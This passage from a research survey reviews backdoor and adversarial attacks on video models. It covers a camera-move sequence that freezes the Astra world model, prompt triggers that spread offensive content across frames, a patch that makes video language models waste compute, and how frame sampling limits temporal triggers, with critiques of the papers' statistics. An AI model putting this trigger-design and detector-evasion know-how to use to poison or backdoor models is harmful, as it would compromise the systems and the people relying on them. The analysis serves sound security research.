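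The paper also describes a cleaner test, which compares the rider in all four frames with the rider in only the last two, but it shows only pictures of four scenes and gives no success rate. The Loose figure can't replace that rate, because the share of Loose windows with the rider in all four frames is unknown. If that share were half, and those windows succeeded 92.5 percent of the time, the rest would have succeeded 64 percent of the time. If it were three quarters, the rest would have succeeded only 36 percent of the time.

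The number of test windows is also unclear. An appendix lists 28 validation windows for the 5 percent setting, but no whole number of successes out of 28 gives 92.5 percent. Most of the percentages for the four-frame test would fit 80 windows. If each set had 80 windows, the 14-point gap would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is reasonably convincing. If each had 28, it would be about 1.5, and chance could easily produce a gap that size.

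The backdoor probably works a little more reliably when the rider appears in more frames, as one would expect from a model trained only on riders that appeared in four frames. This doesn't show that the model uses the order of the frames, since two frames also carry less evidence than four. An experimenter could test this by showing the rider in the first two frames instead of the last two, or in all four frames in reverse order, so that it moves away from the car.

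### A sequence in the controls

The closest thing to an order trigger in this group of models is in the user's camera controls, not the frames. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks Astra, a world model that lets a user steer the camera through a generated scene. The trigger is a fixed series of four camera moves: straight, left turn, straight, right turn. The video then freezes and stops responding to the user's input.

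The training set had 100 clips, 37.5 percent of them poisoned. The attack froze the video in 91.0 percent of tests by an automatic measure and in 89.6 percent according to ten volunteers. The best of five image triggers, a sine pattern in the starting picture, reached 69.4 percent. Two existing detectors for backdoored image generators detected 50 and 18 percent of the triggered inputs.

Wu and colleagues varied the number of moves from two to five, and four worked best. They did not rearrange the moves, which would have been the natural control. Two straights, a left and a right can be put in 12 different orders, and testing the other 11 would show whether the model learned the order or only reacts to some combination of turns. It would also show how often an ordinary user might freeze the video by accident, since going straight, left, straight and right is a normal way to walk around a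 scene.

The claim that the attack preserves quality is doubtful. On inputs without the trigger, the standard measure of distance between real and generated videos (lower is better) rose from 345.7 to 759.1. Wu and colleagues point out that this is close to the best score among the other attacks, but those scores were also poor.

Backdoors in text-to-video models can spread the malicious output across frames, whereas the attacks on classifiers spread the trigger. In *BadVideo*, a trigger in the text prompt makes the model spread offensive content over successive frames, so that each one may look harmless. Human judges found the content in up to 92.3 percent of triggered videos from one model and 93.5 percent from another.

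### Video language models

A video language model answers questions about a video or describes it in words. No published backdoor seems to give such a model a temporal trigger. Backdoor research on the related models for still images is active. For example, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests its defence against six attacks, all of which place the trigger in a still picture.

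*VidDoS* (2026) is the best-documented attack on video language models that is close to a temporal backdoor. It computes a patch that makes the model write long answers, which wastes computing time, and places the same patch in every frame. It poisons no training data, so it is an adversarial attack and not a backdoor, but its reasoning is still relevant to temporal triggers. Video language models keep only some of the frames and pool their features. According to *VidDoS*, this dilutes faint changes spread over the whole picture before they reach the part of the model that writes the answer, so the attack concentrates its change in a patch. The same dilution would put the Fourier trigger of Li and colleagues at a disadvantage, though a backdoored model might pick up a fainter signal than an unpoisoned one because it can learn to respond to its trigger.

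Frame selection is an even larger obstacle. Cao, Song and colleagues reported at the 2026 AAAI conference that most leading video language models take a small number of evenly spaced frames. The models rarely mentioned harmful content the researchers had inserted into videos, although a human viewer could plainly see it. A model that takes 32 frames from a one-minute video keeps about one frame every two seconds. At that spacing, a two-frame lag is lost, and a fast flicker survives only at some video lengths.

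A trigger would have to work on a scale of seconds to survive this. Playing the second half of a video before the first would do so without altering any frame, but it is unclear whether the models would detect the change. *What Happens When* (2025) tests whether they can put the events of a video in order when common sense does not reveal the answer, and finds that they often struggle. *Time Blindness* (2025) uses words, objects and scenes that exist only as patterns over time, which, according to its subtitle, people can see and the models cannot. Newer models may do better on both tests.

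Poor results on such tests don't rule out a backdoor, because the tests measure what a model does without special training. *What Happens When* improved its models' understanding of event order by fine-tuning them on descriptions of one event after another, combined with step-by-step reasoning. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data may be able to teach a model to attend to event order in the same way.
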